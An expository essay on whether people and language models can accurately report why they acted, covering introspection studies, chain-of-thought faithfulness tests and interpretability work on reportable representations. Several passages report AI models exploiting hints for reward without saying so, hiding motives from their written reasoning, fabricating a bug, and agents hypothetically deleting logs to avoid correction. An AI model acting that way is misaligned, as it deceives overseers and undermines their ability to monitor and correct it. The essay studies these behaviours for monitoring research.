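Decoding a goal from both a rat's brain and a neural network shows only that both contain information about the goal. The comparison becomes mechanistic if the parts that represent the goal, the map and the plan affect each other in the same way in both systems, so that researchers can use the effect of an intervention on one to predict the effect of the matching intervention on the other.

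Suppose a rat is heading to one well when researchers change its orbitofrontal activity to represent another. If that activity encodes the goal, the rat's hippocampal sequences should start to lead to the new well, and the rat should follow them, even from a place where it has never started a trip to that well. If researchers damaged the map instead, the rat should still try to reach the right well but take poor routes to it.

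Researchers could run the same test on a language-model agent halfway through a long job by changing its internal representation of the goal and leaving all the text unchanged. If the agent then made a new plan for the new goal, used what it already knew about the job, and kept to that goal after an interruption, its goal would play the same role as the rat's. The researchers would also have to show that damaging the agent's knowledge of the job spoiled the plan without changing the goal. If the agent only mentioned the new goal and carried on with the old steps, they would have found a goal representation that did not control its actions.

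## Can people and language models report why they acted?

An agent can name one goal while acting on another, so its account of its reasons may be wrong. Developers still treat a model's stated reasons as evidence of its goals, much as we ask people why they did something. Psychologists test how reliable people's answers are by secretly influencing a choice and then asking people to explain it. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, and they can also examine a model's internal computations to see how it made the choice.

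### Explaining a choice between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

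In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. Some of them were probably right. If 10% would have said Tide anyway, the cue made no difference to about half of those who said it after learning the pair. The study shows that the students as a group overlooked a cause, but it doesn't show which of them were mistaken.

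Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually can't observe what caused their judgements, so they infer a plausible cause. The best evidence is a study in which students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no better than an outsider's guess.

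These studies have limits. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were just as poor. The influences were also slight, and the judgements were quick and unimportant. People explain their actions more accurately when the cause is conspicuous and plausible. Someone who says they left a room because the fire alarm rang is almost certainly right, although Nisbett and Wilson would say that an onlooker could have given the same explanation.

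The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a different kind of report, in which people say what they are thinking while they work on a problem. For example, someone doing long division aloud can accurately report the numbers held in mind. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache take a similar view in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), writing that human introspection is genuine but largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking.

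### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed immediately in 46 of the 354 switched trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when every later sign of detection is counted. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

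People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some praised features found only in the face they had not picked, which could not have been why they made the original choice. Others evidently remembered something about their real choice, because their reasons fitted only the face they had originally picked. For example, they said a solemn woman had appealed to them because she smiled.

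Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to mention it. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people also miss such switches in studies that take account of attention, engagement and social pressure. But the original experiment concerned a trivial preference, and people might notice a switch in a more important choice, such as a job or a house. The experiment shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be false, but it doesn't show that most explanations are false.

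A more dramatic example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken claw and a snowy scene, so that the left half of his brain saw only the claw and the right half saw only the snow. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, controlled by the left half, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. The left half, which also controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, and he explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Psychologists call this confabulation, inventing an explanation without meaning to deceive. Very few patients have taken part in such experiments, and their brains are unusual, so the results show that confabulation is possible but not how common it is in other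 people.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the hint

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

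Young then tested 12 models and versions, including DeepSeek-R1 again, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a developer who reads only the final answers will miss most of these acknowledgements.

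How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Young also cites a result in which models trained with RL learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This second result is more worrying for safety because developers might look for this kind of exploitation in the models' reasoning.

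The hint test can show that written reasoning left out a cause, but not that the model was hiding the cause or that the steps it did write had no effect. Adding hints is also artificial, but models give unfaithful reasoning without them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for contradictions between answers to opposite questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers swap places, at least one of its arguments must be wrong. Models that reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

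### How a model says it adds

Another 2025 study at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by using two sets of features in parallel. One estimated the size of the total and the other computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

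The explanation describes addition well but is a poor account of how the model did it. Like the students who had not read about the crib, the model could have given this explanation without any access to its own process. Language models learn from human writing, so they can produce a plausible human reason for almost anything. But one example of mental arithmetic cannot show how often their explanations differ from their methods. If the model had written out the carrying before answering, the written steps might have become its real method.

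A test of whether a model has any access to its own states needs a cause that the model can't guess from the text. In further experiments in 2025, Anthropic's researchers recorded a model's internal activity for a concept such as "bread", inserted it into the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The model sometimes said yes and named the right concept. General knowledge can't explain a correct answer, because nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept. However, detecting an inserted concept is much simpler than identifying which of many influences led to a decision.

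### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went further by looking for the internal activity that a model can report. They started with the average effect of activity in one layer of the network on activity in the last:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

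Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts. Gurnee and colleagues used it to find, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are active at any moment, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the network's activity. The researchers call this part of the activity the J-space.

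In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They divided the model's internal representation of each item into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. When they replaced the part inside the J-space with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the part outside it.

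That result follows partly from the method, which picks out activity by its effect on the model's output. More surprisingly, the same activity also affects reasoning the model never writes down. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" was active in its J-space. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials.

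Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after a French sentence is inserted | Yes | Yes |

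The model can therefore act on information while reporting something different. Something similar happened when it continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke each line in about the right place, but no character count appeared in its J-space. The number appeared there only when the model was asked for the count and answered 46. People can similarly catch a ball without being able to say how they did it.

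Gurnee and colleagues also repeated a version of the inserted-thought test. When they inserted the pattern for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the question, the model named the right word in most trials. When they inserted nothing but started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already active in the J-space, so the answer reflected something inside the model, but the claim that someone had put it there was false.

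The name "global workspace" comes from a theory, developed in part by Dehaene and Naccache, that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Researchers at Eleos AI Research, who contributed to the same commentary, think the evidence strongly supports a privileged set of representations but doesn't yet establish that they form a single workspace. They remain very uncertain whether models have experiences, but the evidence about what a model can report doesn't depend on the answer.

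### Reasoning before an action and explaining it afterwards

Like people, language models can build an explanation from general knowledge of what usually causes what. But a model's written reasoning can also be part of how it reaches a decision, because each word it writes becomes input for the next. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model got much worse at answering maths problems directly, but its performance fell much less when it wrote out the steps. Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. Young cites one such study, in which the dependence varied considerably from task to task.

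So what an agent writes before deleting a log is usually better evidence of its goal than what it says when someone asks about the deletion later. Even then, silence proves little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent deletes logs to avoid correction, and that an agent with this motive would mention it in its reasoning 25% of the time. If no other agent would mention it, the probability of the motive after finding no mention is

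$$\frac{0.1\times0.75}{0.1\times0.75+0.9}\approx 7.7\%,$$

hardly lower than before. If agents with the motive mentioned it 90% of the time, the probability would fall to about 1.1%. (The 25% is borrowed from the hint test, and the rate for motives could be quite different.) An explicit plan to avoid correction would be much stronger evidence, though the agent might be playing a character from a story about rogue AI.

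Training can change how much the reasoning reveals. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning it had become harder to tell from its models' reasoning what they were doing. Penalising models for writing about bad motives could make this worse by teaching them to leave the motives out.

Training a model to state good principles can still improve its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give an honest, principled answer if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions on summaries of work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the ethical words that training had added to its J-space raised the score to 0.22, so the words it had learned to say were affecting its behaviour.

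Inspecting the J-space can also reveal things a model doesn't write. In a model trained to write malicious code, "secretly" and "trick" were active at the start of its replies to ordinary requests. But the method identifies only concepts with single-token names, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as line-breaking does. For example, if an agent deleted logs out of habit, the J-space might show no sign of it.

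Developers can treat an agent's stated goal as a prediction about its behavior and test it. Suppose an agent says it deleted a log to free disk space. Developers can describe the situation to another copy and ask why an agent might delete the log. If the copy gives the same reason, the original explanation may contain no more self-knowledge than an outsider's guess. They can then run the task again with plenty of free space. If the agent still deletes the log, saving space was not its main reason.
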